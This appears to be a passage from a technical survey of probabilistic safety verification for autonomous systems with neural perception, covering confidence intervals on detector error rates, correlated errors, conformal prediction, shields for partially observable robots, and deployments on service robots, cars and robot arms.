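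PRISM combines these probabilities with the controller and the aircraft's motion to compute the probability that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns more than 35 degrees from the taxiway's direction. An analysis of 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop, although the network has 24 layers and processes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels. Tracing much smaller images through much smaller networks took hundreds of GPU-hours.

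### How far to trust a measured error rate

Suppose a detector misses a person in 2 of 400 labelled images. The measured miss rate is 0.5%, but a worse detector could also have missed only two by luck. The Clopper-Pearson interval accounts for this. For 95% confidence, its upper limit is the rate $p$ at which two or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{2}\binom{400}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{400-i} = 0.025$$

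Solving this equation gives an upper limit of about 1.8%. A similar equation for two or more misses gives a lower limit of 0.06%. An error that never appears in the sample may still have a rate above zero. For example, TaxiNet never classified "left" as "right" in 2,101 images, but the upper limit for that error rate is 0.18%.

The risks of error for a model's intervals add up. If a detector has a separate miss rate for each of 20 distance ranges, each rate's interval needs 99.75% confidence to give 95% confidence in the whole model. With 2 misses in 400 images, the higher confidence level raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 1.8% to 2.7%.

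Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried to carry such uncertainty to the final result, but their tool could not handle more than four steps in two hours. An interval MDP makes the calculation much easier. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses one for a car that brakes when a detector recognises a stationary vehicle ahead.

The detection rate also changes within each distance range. In one test by Cleaveland and colleagues, a simulated detector recognises the obstacle with probability 0.62 at 30 m and 0.38 at 40 m. The Clopper-Pearson interval for this range describes the average, about 0.5, and with enough data it becomes so narrow that it excludes the true rates at both ends. They therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data and extend each interval in both directions by the change across the range, here 0.24. Narrower ranges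 need less widening, but each contains fewer images, so its Clopper-Pearson interval is wider.

They then applied the method to YOLO11, a widely used detector, using 181,000 images from 500 simulated approaches in CARLA. As a check, they ran the complete braking system 500 times from 50 m at 20 m/s, and it crashed 330 times. Their bounds on the probability of safety agreed with this result for every width of distance range they tried. Without the widening, the bounds were correct only for narrow ranges. A model that treated the measured rates as exact never produced correct bounds. The guarantee assumes that the fitted curve captures the largest change within each range, which they have not proved.

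### Errors that persist

A detector that misses a person in one frame may detect them in the next, a fraction of a second later. If the misses in ten successive frames are independent and the miss rate is 1.8%, the probability of missing all ten is 0.018¹⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸. If the misses are fully correlated, perhaps because the person is wearing dark clothes at night, a detector that misses the first frame misses all ten, and the probability can be as high as 1.8%.

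The models of Păsăreanu and Cleaveland assume that errors depend only on the current state, so at a given distance, the chance of an error in one frame does not depend on errors in earlier frames. Using an interval for the miss rate does not remove this assumption. The worst case in an interval MDP may have a miss rate of 1.8% at every step, but the model checker still multiplies these probabilities.

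Even partial correlation between errors can make the result badly wrong. Suppose the detector misses 1% of people in 90% of the frames they appear in, and misses everyone else in 0.1% of frames. Its overall miss rate is about 1%, so a model with independent errors gives a probability of about 10⁻²⁰ for ten successive misses, while the true probability is 0.35%.

Correlation also affects the confidence interval, because the Clopper-Pearson formula assumes independent examples. If the 400 images show only 20 people and both misses involve the same person, the sample contains one problem case in 20, and the upper limit for the share of such people is about 25%. In the YOLO11 experiment, each approach contributes eight or nine images to a 5 m distance range. If the detector gave the same answer for every image in such a group, the confidence interval should be about three times as wide.

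The same issue affects a safety check that Păsăreanu and colleagues added to TaxiNet. The check rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong, about 17.9% of the total, and the system then takes another picture. It gives up after ten rejections in a row, which would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁸ at any given step if the images were independent. But if the low sun caused the first rejection, it will probably cause the next nine.

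An engineer who can identify a lasting cause of perception errors can add it to the model. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) did this for lighting in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*. They split the TaxiNet images into bright and dark, and found that the network read the heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They built a separate error model for each kind of lighting and kept the lighting constant for 20 steps at a time. The table shows the greatest probability that the aircraft goes too far off course within 40 steps, given a probability of at least 0.9 that it starts on the centre line and pointing straight.

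| Lighting | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Redrawn at every step | 30.7% |

The last row uses a single error model for all the images. Its 31% is far too high for an aircraft that taxis in steady bright light and far too low for one that taxis in the dark. Watson and colleagues caution that the percentages come from a very coarse model of the aircraft.

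They also derived a bound for journeys of any length. If each stretch of 20 steps fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, and each stretch that does not fail leaves the aircraft in a condition where the same limit applies to the next, then the probability of failure within $k$ stretches is at most $1-(1-\epsilon)^k$. They proved that both conditions hold in bright light for $\epsilon = 0.01$, which gives a bound of 9.6% for ten stretches. For any sequence of bright and dark stretches they used $\epsilon = 0.306$, which gives 84% for five stretches.

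This approach requires labelled data for each cause and does not account for causes that nobody has thought of. A perception contract avoids this problem by permitting any sequence of estimates within its bounds, so the proof holds however strongly the errors are correlated. But it gives no guarantee once an estimate falls outside the bounds.

### Conformal prediction and the robot's own actions

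With conformal prediction, the engineer first chooses how often the answer should be right, and the method returns a set of answers large enough to achieve this. Suppose the engineer wants a position estimate that is right 95% of the time and has 400 labelled images that the network did not train on. The method sorts the network's 400 errors by size and takes the one at position

$$\lceil (400+1) \times 0.95 \rceil = 381.$$

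If the 381st smallest error is 0.3 m, the system reports every new estimate as a range of ±0.3 m. This works because the new error is equally likely to take any of the 401 places in the ranking, so it is among the 381 smallest with probability at least 381/401, or just over 95%. This holds for any network and any error distribution.

It needs the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 401 examples is equally likely. Scarbro and Mangal (2026) point out in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* that a change of controller can break this condition, because the robot then visits different states. The effect could be large for TaxiNet. The network read the aircraft's position band correctly in 62% of all images, but in 84% of those from the central band and 25% of those from the far left. Only 398 of the 11,108 images came from the far left.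 An aircraft that drifts left sees such views much more often than they appear in the test data, and the network's own errors can cause the drift.

Measuring error rates separately for each state avoids this difficulty, because the controller affects how often the robot visits a state but not how well the network performs there. Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of each observation in each state, and base a shield on an interval POMDP with these intervals. They distinguish the effect of a new controller from "deployment shift", in which the error rates themselves change. Their guarantee holds after such a shift only if the new rates remain within the intervals.

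Another option is to treat each complete run as a single example and record its largest error. The resulting guarantee holds even if errors within a run are correlated. But a 99% guarantee requires at least 99 runs, and it applies only to runs with the same controller in the same conditions.

### Validating the error model somewhere new

Perception error rates measured at one airport may not apply at another. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, August 2025) proposes combining the proof with a test of its perception model on data from the new place. The method first builds an interval MDP from Clopper-Pearson intervals for the measured error rates, and a model checker computes a lower bound on the probability of success. It then uses labelled data from the new environment and Bayes' rule to calculate how likely it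 is that the error rates there lie within the original intervals.

For the person detector, the original interval runs from 0.06% to 1.8%. Suppose the engineer tests it on 400 images from the new place and treats all miss rates as equally likely beforehand. If the detector again misses two people, there is about a 97% probability that its miss rate in the new place lies within the original interval. If it misses twelve, the probability falls to about 3%, and the old proof gives almost no assurance there.

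The result is a nested guarantee, such as 97% confidence that the robot succeeds with a probability of at least 0.9. Wider intervals raise the confidence because they are more likely to include the new error rates, but they also allow worse behaviour, which lowers the success probability that the model checker can guarantee.

Peper and colleagues first tried the method on a simulated agent that moves to a target whose position it can only estimate. In four environments with the original kind of sensor noise, the calculated confidence was between 65% and 78%. In ten others, where the estimates had a large constant bias, the confidence was zero and the agent's success rate was between 2.5% and 50.5%. They left out environments with a smaller bias because they could not tell whether the original model still applied to them. The experiment shows that the method detects large changes, but it does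 not show how the method handles small ones.

Peper and colleagues also tested a standard control problem in which a car must build momentum to climb a hill. A vision network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The model divided position and speed into 1,008 cells, with 100 images for each. They proved that the car reaches the top with probability at least 0.9991 from two starting states, both only a few steps from the goal. Building the model took five minutes for these two state variables, and they call scalability the method's most obvious limitation.

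The theorem requires the new error rates to lie within the intervals in every state. States with little new data would make confidence in this very low, so Peper and colleagues instead calculate a separate confidence figure for each state and report the median. An environment could therefore pass this test even if perception had become much worse in 40% of its states.

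## Can checking each action keep an unverified controller safe?

Most of the proofs described so far apply to one controller, and an engineer has to redo them whenever it changes. A shield checks each action the controller proposes before it reaches the motors, and blocks those that could violate the specification. The proof concerns only the shield and a model of the robot, so it still holds when the controller changes. The controller can therefore be a neural network of any size, or one that is still learning.

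If the corridor robot can read its cell, the shield only has to block left turns in cells 1 to 3, because moving right is safe in every cell and turning left is safe only in cell 4. With this shield, even a controller that picks actions at random never causes a collision. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) explain in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that such a shield also never interferes with a controller that is already safe. Both properties depend on reading the state correctly.

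### Two rules for a hidden state

A shield that does not know the robot's true state can follow one of two rules. The strict rule allows an action only if it is safe in every state the robot may be in (the belief support). The threshold rule allows an action if the belief gives it a high enough probability of being safe.

In the corridor with the door sensor, the robot saw "door", moved right and saw "no door". The table shows how both rules apply to a left turn at that point and after further moves, assuming moves never fail.

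| Situation | Possible cells | Probability that a left turn is safe | Strict rule | Threshold of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After "no door" | 2, 3, 4 | 0.54 | block | block |
| One more move, then "door" | 3, 4 | 0.22 | block | block |
| One more move, then "no door" | 3, 4 | 0.91 | block | admit |
| Two more moves | 4 | 1 | admit | admit |

The rules give different results in the third case. The threshold rule saves the robot one move, but one in eleven such turns ends in a collision.

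If moves can fail, the strict rule never allows the turn, so the robot is safe but never delivers anything. Under the threshold rule, two more moves are usually enough.

### Shields that track every possible state

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2023) applies the strict rule to robots that learn by trial and error. Before training, a solver searches for "winning" belief supports, from which some controller reaches the goal with probability 1 and never enters an unsafe state. During training, the shield updates the support after each action and observation, and allows an action only if every support that could follow is also winning.

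The test includes the goal because a shield that only forbids collisions can let the robot reach a point where the shield has to block every action. Even with the goal included, the shield does not steer the robot towards it, so the robot is certain to arrive eventually only if its controller keeps trying all the allowed actions.

The shield requires a model that lists which transitions are possible, but not how likely they are. If the specification only forbids unsafe states, the list may include transitions that never happen, which simply makes the shield more restrictive. If the robot must also reach a goal, the list must be exact, because the proof that the robot will reach it might rely on a transition that does not exist.

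The team tested the shields on six grid tasks with 5,000 training episodes each. The learning robot violated the specification in 3,153 episodes on average without a shield, and continued to violate it after training, but never did so with one. The shield also sped up learning in several tasks. In one maze, a robot acting at random crashed after about 12 steps, too early to find the exit. With the shield, it reached the exit after about 47 steps and received the reward it was supposed to learn from.

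Carr and colleagues also tried removing the shield after 1,000 episodes. The robot committed 1,867 violations during the rest of its training when they switched the shield off abruptly, but only 27 when they phased it out by applying it less and less often. The robot had largely learned to imitate the shield, but this did not guarantee safety.

### Shields inside a planner

*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) compares two ways to shield a planner such as POMCP, which simulates many possible futures before each action. The simpler method removes forbidden actions from the robot's immediate choices before the search begins. The other also checks every action inside the simulated futures.

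Their introductory example is a 6 × 6 grid on which the robot moves one cell with probability 0.8 and slides two with probability 0.2. The robot is in column 2 or 3 of the top row, and there is an obstacle in column 5. Moving east could take the robot to column 3, 4 or 5, so the shield blocks that move. Without the shield, the POMCP planner chose to move east and the robot hit the obstacle. A collision subtracted only 5 points in this example and reaching the goal added 1,000, so the penalty had little influence on the planner's choices.

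On nine test models, the planner POMCP without a shield entered unsafe states an average of 0.5 to 192 times per run, depending on the model. With a shield it never did in ten runs per model, and planning took about as long. Plans were usually better when the shield checked the simulated futures and not only the immediate choices, because otherwise the planner bases its decisions on futures that include actions the shield will later forbid. On a 12 × 12 grid where the robot has to refuel, the average score was 934 points when the shield checked simulated futures and −248 when it checked only immediate choices.

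The safety argument requires the support to contain every possible state, but POMCP represents its belief with samples, 10,000 in these tests. That many independent samples would miss a state with a probability of 0.0001 more than a third of the time, and the shield would then not account for that state.

### Splitting a large model

To keep the number of supports manageable in large models, Sheng and colleagues divided their grids into rooms and computed the winning supports room by room, starting from the goal. Three of their models were too large to solve whole within an hour, but the divided method solved them all, including a model of a rock-sampling robot with 1.2 million states.

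*Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) builds a separate shield for each part of the model. Each shield tracks only the possible states in its own part, which limits the size of its supports. Each part includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield also checks moves that leave the part. The robot may take an action only if all the shields allow it.

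On a 20 × 20 grid with hidden traps, dividing the shield reduced the states per shield from 401 to 145, and the number of possible supports from about 5 × 10¹²⁰ to 4 × 10⁴³. The whole computation took 27 minutes, while the undivided method had not finished after 28 hours. Robots with the divided shields committed no violations in training and completed 75% of their training runs, compared with 90% for robots with an undivided shield and 25% for robots with no shield.

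The largest model that Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu list has 49,235 states, about five times as many as the largest that the method solved without divisions. This suggests a smaller gain in scale than the two orders of magnitude they describe. They also chose the divisions by hand.

Dividing the problem can make a shield more cautious than necessary. In one of Sheng and colleagues' grids, a robot just inside a room can reach the goal safely only by stepping back through the door and trying again. The analysis of each room relies on the other room's result, so neither analysis accepts the starting cell, although a safe plan exists. Separate shields can also leave the robot with no permitted action, for example when one allows only "left" and another allows only "right".

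### From measured error rates to a set of beliefs

The strict rule works badly with a camera that sometimes confuses many states. An aircraft left of the centre line needs the opposite correction from one on the right. When the aircraft may be on either side, the strict rule treats a 0.49 chance of being on the left the same as a 0.0001 chance. The threshold rule uses these probabilities, but they depend on the camera's error rates, which an engineer can only estimate from a finite set of labelled images.

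Scarbro and Mangal therefore base their shield on an interval POMDP, which treats the robot's motion as known exactly but gives each observation probability only as a Clopper-Pearson interval. Every choice of probabilities within the intervals leads to a different belief, so the shield has to track a set of beliefs instead of one.

It starts from a list of the actions that would be allowed in each state if the robot could see it. If $\Omega(s)$ is the set of allowed actions in state $s$ and $\hat{\mathcal B}$ is a set that contains every possible belief, the shield admits action $a$ only if

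$$\min_{b \in \hat{\mathcal B}} \;\sum_{s:\,a \in \Omega(s)} b(s) \;\ge\; \beta.$$

The sum is the probability that the robot is in a state where $a$ is allowed. This probability must reach the threshold $\beta$ even under the least favourable belief.

Computing the exact set of beliefs is impractical because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal instead enclose the set in a box that gives a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. To update the box, the shield solves two linear programs per state, one for each limit. Each program minimizes or maximizes a linear expression under linear constraints, which computers can do reliably.

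The robot's motion fits this format, since the probability of each state after a move is a weighted sum of the probabilities before it. The observation does not. It multiplies the probability $y$ of a state by the probability $w$ of the reading in that state, and both are uncertain. The shield replaces the product $u = yw$ with linear inequalities that every possible product satisfies. For example, if $y$ is at least $L$ and $w$ is at least $w^-$, then $(y-L)(w-w^-)$ cannot be negative, which gives

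$$u \ge w^- y + L w - L w^-.$$

The other limits on $y$ and $w$ give three similar inequalities. The inequalities also allow some values that are not true products, so the box may be larger than necessary, but it never leaves out a possible belief. Making the probabilities add up to 1 requires a division, but a standard change of variables turns the resulting problem back into a linear program with the same answer.

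Scarbro and Mangal work through a two-state case, which could describe a parked robot that is either at a door or beside a blank wall. The probability that it is at the door is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the sensor now reports "door". The measured intervals follow.

| True position | Probability of "door" | Probability of "no door" | "Door", after combining both |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the door | 0.65 to 0.95 | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.7 to 0.9 |
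| At the wall | 0.10 to 0.50 | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.2 to 0.4 |

The last column is narrower because the two readings' probabilities must add up to 1. If "no door" has a probability of at least 0.10 at the door, "door" can have at most 0.90 there.

The new belief is lowest if the old one was 0.4, the sensor is poor at recognising doors (0.7) and it often mistakes walls for doors (0.4). It is highest in the opposite case:

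$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.538, \qquad \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.871.$$

If turning left is safe only at the door, the shield allows the turn at a threshold of 0.5 and blocks it at 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of every interval would calculate a single belief of 0.73 and allow the turn at both thresholds.

### How a guarantee per step decays

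Passing the test once does not make a whole journey safe. Suppose that an allowed action keeps the robot in the safe region with probability at least $\gamma$. Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the true error rates lie within the intervals, the robot stays safe for $H$ steps with probability at least

$$(\beta\gamma)^H.$$

In their test models $\gamma$ is 1, so only the threshold matters. With a threshold of 0.95 per step, the guarantee over 20 steps is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. They compared such guarantees with simulated runs of a 16-state model of the taxiing aircraft.

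| Threshold | Guaranteed probability of safety over 20 steps | Runs without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.04 | 56.5% |
| 0.90 | 0.12 | 74.5% |
| 0.95 | 0.36 | 66.0% |

Each row comes from 200 runs, so the drop in the last row may be due to chance. The aircraft did much better than the guarantee because the proof assumes the worst permitted risk at every step. But an engineer who needs a proof can rely only on the middle column. A guarantee of 0.9 would require a threshold of about 0.995 for 20 steps and 0.9999 for 1,000. At these thresholds, the rule is almost as strict as one that considers every possible state.

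A shield could instead keep a running total of the risk taken so far and become strict when the total reaches a limit. Heck and colleagues show that this does not fully solve the problem even when the robot can see its state. Suppose a robot is sent left or right at a fork with equal probability. On each side it can take a safe route or a shortcut that always ends in a crash, and the total probability of a crash must be at most 0.5. A controller that takes the shortcut only on the left or only on the right meets this limit, but one that takes the shortcut on both sides always crashes.

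During any single run, the shield observes what the controller does on only one side of the fork. If the shield is designed for the best case on the other side, it allows both shortcuts and the robot always crashes. If it is designed for the worst case, it forbids both and interferes with controllers that meet the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are models in which no shield can guarantee the limit without interfering with some controller that already meets it.

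A shield can still decide in advance to allow the shortcut on one side only. Heck and colleagues build such shields from records of earlier runs, adding one permitted choice at a time and checking the total risk after each addition. The shield may grow only between runs, because a shield that grew during a run could permit the left shortcut in one run and the right shortcut in another, and the controller could again exceed the limit.

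### Failing or getting stuck

Many earlier shields compare each action with the safest one available, so they always allow the robot at least one action. But even the safest action may be dangerous, and these shields do not limit the overall risk. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) instead applies the same fixed limit $\lambda$ to the risk of every action. If the robot sees its state and never gets stuck in one where every action exceeds the limit, its probability of failing within $n$ steps is provably at most $1-(1-\lambda)^n$.

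Runs often get stuck when some of the state is hidden. Scarbro and Mangal tested five shields with controllers trained by reinforcement learning. If the shield blocked every action, they ended the run and counted it as stuck. For each shield at its safest setting, the table shows the share of 200 runs that failed and the share that got stuck.

| What the shield uses | Taxiing, 16 states | Grid with obstacles, 50 states | Refuelling grid, 344 states |
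|---|---|---|---|
| Box around all beliefs | 25.5% failed, 21.5% stuck | 5.5% failed, 80.5% stuck | infeasible |
| 500 sampled beliefs | 26.5% failed, 26.5% stuck | 8.5% failed, 86% stuck | 0% failed, 100% stuck |
| One belief, from average error rates | 35.5% failed, 15.5% stuck | 16% failed, 52.5% stuck | 0% failed, 84% stuck |
| Latest reading only | 8.5% failed, 91.5% stuck | 1% failed, 99% stuck | 0% failed, 97.5% stuck |
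| Belief supports | 9% failed, 91% stuck | 1% failed, 99% stuck | infeasible |

On the taxiing model, the support-based shield had no winning support, so it could not guarantee safety from any starting point. The box did better because it uses the probabilities, but a quarter of the runs still failed. Scarbro and Mangal attribute this mainly to the camera. Several positions remain plausible after a reading, and a shield cannot recover the missing information.

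The ranking changes if the aim is to complete as many runs as possible. The shield with a single belief then completed 63% of the taxiing runs, compared with 53% for the box. On the refuelling grid, with a low threshold of 0.5, the shield that used only the latest reading completed 97% of runs and failed in 3%. In a fourth model, where a cart balances a pole, every shield that could run completed about 98% of runs without getting stuck. The readings in that model nearly identify the state, so the more elaborate methods add little.

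The box is practical only for small models because it takes so long to compute. One check with the box took 83 milliseconds on the taxiing model, compared with 9 microseconds for a single belief. A model with 344 states would need at least 688 linear programs per update, each with about 1,400 variables. Sampling beliefs is faster but can miss the least favourable one, so that version has no proof.

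The shield of Scarbro and colleagues faces the same trade-off between failing and getting stuck. It uses conformal prediction to turn each image into a set of possible states and permits only actions allowed in all of them. In a comparison on simulated taxiing images, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck when the sets had 99.5% confidence. At 95% confidence, no runs got stuck, but 75% failed. Larger sets are more likely to contain states that need different actions, and this shield does not use earlier images to narrow them down.

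### When the shield admits nothing

Scarbro and colleagues write that a robot in this situation can stop, take another reading, alert an operator or hand over to manual control. Their experiments include none of these options, and the aircraft in their taxiing model moves forward at every step. If an engineer added "stop" to the model and stopping were always safe, the shield would always have an action to allow, and the aircraft would wait in many of the runs where it now gets stuck. Stopping suits a delivery robot in a corridor, as long as the shield accounts for braking distance, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight.

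A second reading can be enough for the shield to allow an action it had blocked. If the robot beside the door or wall sees "door" again, the lower limit on its belief rises from 0.538 to 0.67, and the shield allows the turn at a threshold of 0.6. This holds only if errors in the two readings are independent, and they are not if a shadow on the wall causes both. A different kind of observation is more useful. In one of Carr and colleagues' tasks, a robot has to avoid a faster robot that it can see only at close range, but it can scan the whole grid instead of moving. When the shield blocked two of its moves, the robot scanned, which reduced the number of places where the other robot might be.

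The robot can also take the safest available action whenever a shield blocks its choice, as in Heck and colleagues' work. When the state is hidden, this keeps the robot moving but gives up the per-step guarantee. *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) describes a more flexible test. Experts write rules about the belief, and the shield measures how far the current belief is from satisfying them. The shield can then accept a belief that nearly satisfies the rules, but its safety depends on the rules themselves.

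Handing over to a person works only if the person has time to react. Scarbro and colleagues suggest treating an empty list of actions as an early warning and calculating before deployment how often it will occur. If that is too often, the engineer can raise the risk limit or make the shield look further ahead. In one of their examples with visible states, either change alone kept the robot from ever getting stuck.

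## Which guarantees have been carried onto physical robots?

Carr, Sheng, Scarbro and their colleagues all tested their shields in simulation. Other methods have run only briefly on real machines. Vahs and colleagues flew a quadrotor in a corridor 20 times, and Leeman and colleagues ran a TurtleBot in an office three times. Engineers have brought formal methods, or approximations of them, closer to everyday use in service robots, cars, robot arms and a humanoid, and in each case they had to decide what to prove, what to leave out and how far to trust the sensors.

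### Service robots on room-level maps

The longest record comes from STRANDS, a European research project that put wheeled robots into an office building in England and a care home in Vienna. The robots checked whether fire exits were open, guided visitors and displayed information on a screen. *The STRANDS Project* (Hawes, Burbridge and colleagues, 2016) gives these figures for the first four deployments.

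| Deployment | Distance | Tasks completed | Continuous runs | Longest run | Share of permitted time spent on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care home, 2014 | 27.9 km | 1,985 | 18 | 7 days | 39% |
| Office, 2014 | 20.6 km | 963 | 18 | 7 days | 18% |
| Care home, 2015 | 23.4 km | 865 | 5 | 15 days | 54% |
| Office, 2015 | 44.3 km | 4,631 | 2 | 28 days | 51% |

In the project's later years, the robots planned with the model checker PRISM. *Probabilistic planning with formal performance guarantees for mobile service robots* (Lacerda, Faruq and colleagues, 2019) describes the method. An engineer marks useful places on a map of the building and connects them with edges. The robot logs each journey along an edge, and the software uses these logs to predict the probability of getting through and the expected travel time for any hour of the day. These predictions and the robot's other actions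 form an MDP.

PRISM then computes a policy that, in strict order of priority, maximises the probability of completing the task, maximises the expected progress if the robot cannot complete everything, and minimises the expected time. In one example, a robot has to visit three rooms, and each door is open with probability 0.9. The direct route has a 20% chance of taking the robot to a place it must avoid, which would reduce its probability of success to 0.9³ × 0.8, or 0.58. The policy therefore takes a detour and succeeds with probability 0.73. If the robot finds a door closed, it still visits the remaining rooms, whereas a policy that only maximises the probability of full success stops.

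The planner does not know in advance whether a door is open, so the model treats this hidden state as the random result of a "check door" action, which the robot must perform before it drives through. The problem remains an MDP only because Lacerda and colleagues assume that the check is always right. The model also grows exponentially with the number of doors. If each door can be unchecked, open or closed, ten doors give 59,049 combinations.

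The largest environment was an office of more than 2,000 m² in Milton Keynes, with 94 places on the map and four doors where the robot had to wait for help. One task was to collect an object from one person and deliver it to another. The model for this task had 10,976 states, and building it, solving it and preparing the policy for the robot took less than seven seconds. Lacerda and colleagues do not report how often the deliveries succeeded, so readers cannot compare the computed probabilities with the results for this task.

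The model also treats the learned probabilities as exact. If a robot has crossed an edge 20 times without a failure, the Clopper-Pearson interval still includes failure rates of up to 17%. An interval MDP would account for this uncertainty.

The plan also assumes that the robot's position is known. The robots located themselves by comparing laser readings with a fixed map, and reset their position estimate whenever they docked to charge. Hawes and colleagues found that walls and other permanent features kept this estimate from degrading, even though people and furniture moved.

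A separate program, not covered by the proof, handled obstacle avoidance. In the 2015 deployments, 900 of the robots' 2,288 attempts to recover from navigation failures succeeded, meaning that no new failure followed within a minute or a metre.

| Problem | Recovery attempts | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Bumper pressed, so the robot asks people to push it free | 325 | 54% |
| No path found | 1,700 | 42% |
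| Stuck on carpet | 263 | 6% |

The robot often tried several times before it got free, so the share of incidents it eventually resolved was higher than the share of attempts that succeeded. The MDP represents all this only as a lower probability or a longer time for an edge. It leaves out the events that ended the seven runs of 2015. A decorator switched off one robot, bugs in the team's own software ended two runs, and faults in other software or hardware ended four. The 28-day run stopped when the motors no longer responded to commands.

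### Cars that verify each manoeuvre

A service robot can learn how often an edge fails because it crosses the same edge hundreds of times, but a car meets a new arrangement of road users at every junction. *Using Online Verification to Prevent Autonomous Vehicles from Causing Accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) therefore verifies each manoeuvre just before the car carries it out. The paper proves "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes a collision, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules.

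An ordinary planner proposes a path. The verifier takes the first part of it and adds a fallback manoeuvre that ends in a safe state, for example at a standstill before a junction. If the combined path avoids every position that other road users could legally occupy, the car drives the first part while the verifier checks the next proposal. If that proposal fails, the car carries out the fallback it already has. The car therefore always has a verified way to reach safety.

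Koschi and Althoff (2021), in *Set-Based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, explain how to compute the positions other road users could reach. One over-approximation contains every point a road user could reach in any direction with limited acceleration, and another contains every point it could reach by following the lanes. Both include all legal movements, so their overlap does too, and it is smaller than either. If a driver breaks a rule, the verifier stops relying on that rule for that driver.

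The same calculation covers areas hidden from the sensors. The verifier assumes that a road user could be anywhere in them, moving at any legal speed.

Suppose a car approaches a crossing at 6 m/s, with its front 10 m away. Traffic on the side road has priority and may drive at up to 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s. A building hides everything on the side road more than 15 m from the crossing. The set of possible hidden vehicles therefore starts with all distances of 15 m or more and all speeds from 0 to 8.33 m/s. The closest of these is a vehicle just out of sight at full speed, which is $15 - 8.33\,t$ metres from the crossing after $t$ seconds. For each time interval, the verifier uses the closest position within that interval, so the check also covers the times between steps.

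| Time interval | Closest a hidden vehicle could be | Closest the car's front would be |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 s | 10.8 m | 7 m |
| 0.5 to 1 s | 6.7 m | 4 m |
| 1 to 1.5 s | 2.5 m | 1 m |
| 1.5 to 2 s | on the crossing | on the crossing |

The two sets overlap in the last interval, so the verifier rejects a plan to drive straight across. It then considers driving on for a moment and braking afterwards. With a delay of 0.3 s and a deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs

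$$6 \times 0.3 + \frac{6^2}{2 \times 6} = 4.8\ \text{m}$$

to stop. It has 10 m, so it may continue for another short planning cycle, and as it moves forward it sees further round the corner.

Suppose the car can see 22 m up the side road from 5 m before the crossing, and that stretch is empty. A hidden vehicle now needs at least 22 / 8.33 = 2.64 s to arrive. If the crossing is 4 m wide and the car is 4.5 m long, its rear clears the crossing after (5 + 4 + 4.5) / 6 = 2.25 s, so the verifier accepts the plan and the car crosses without stopping. If the view still ended at 15 m, a vehicle could arrive after 1.8 s, and the car would have to brake.

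The proof considers only legal behaviour by other drivers, so it does not exclude a collision with one who breaks the speed limit. A driver who comes round the corner at 50 km/h covers 22 m in 1.58 s and could hit the car on the crossing.

The proof also assumes that the sensors detect every road user in the visible area and measure its position and speed within known error bounds. The verifier can allow for measurement errors by enlarging the starting sets. But if a detector misses a pedestrian in plain view, the pedestrian is in neither the visible nor the hidden set, and the proof no longer holds.

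Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested their method on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The automated car carried out only safe manoeuvres, even with a planner that ignored all other road users. In *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (2021), Pek and Althoff demonstrated fallback manoeuvres on a real car. A few scenarios can show that the computation keeps up with a moving vehicle, but they are not enough to establish how often perception errors would violate the assumptions in everyday traffic.

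### Robot arms that can always stop

*Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) uses a similar fallback for robot arms that work near people. A neural network chooses the arm's movements. Before each movement begins, a shield adds a stopping motion and checks whether the arm would be at rest before any part of a person could reach it. If the check fails, the arm performs the last stopping motion that passed.

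Suppose a person's hand can move at up to 1.6 m/s, a common figure in machine safety. The cameras report its position with a delay of 0.05 s and an error of up to 2 cm. The next movement lasts 0.05 s, and the arm then needs 0.2 s to stop. In these 0.3 s the hand can travel 1.6 × 0.3 = 0.48 m. With the 2 cm error added, the shield requires a gap of at least 0.50 m between the measured hand and the space the arm will sweep through. If the arm moves more slowly and can stop in 0.1 s, 0.34 m is enough.

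The shield checks one short movement at a time, so it needs no grid over the arm's 14 state variables. It only has to enclose the space the movement sweeps through and the space the person could reach, both of which are three-dimensional.

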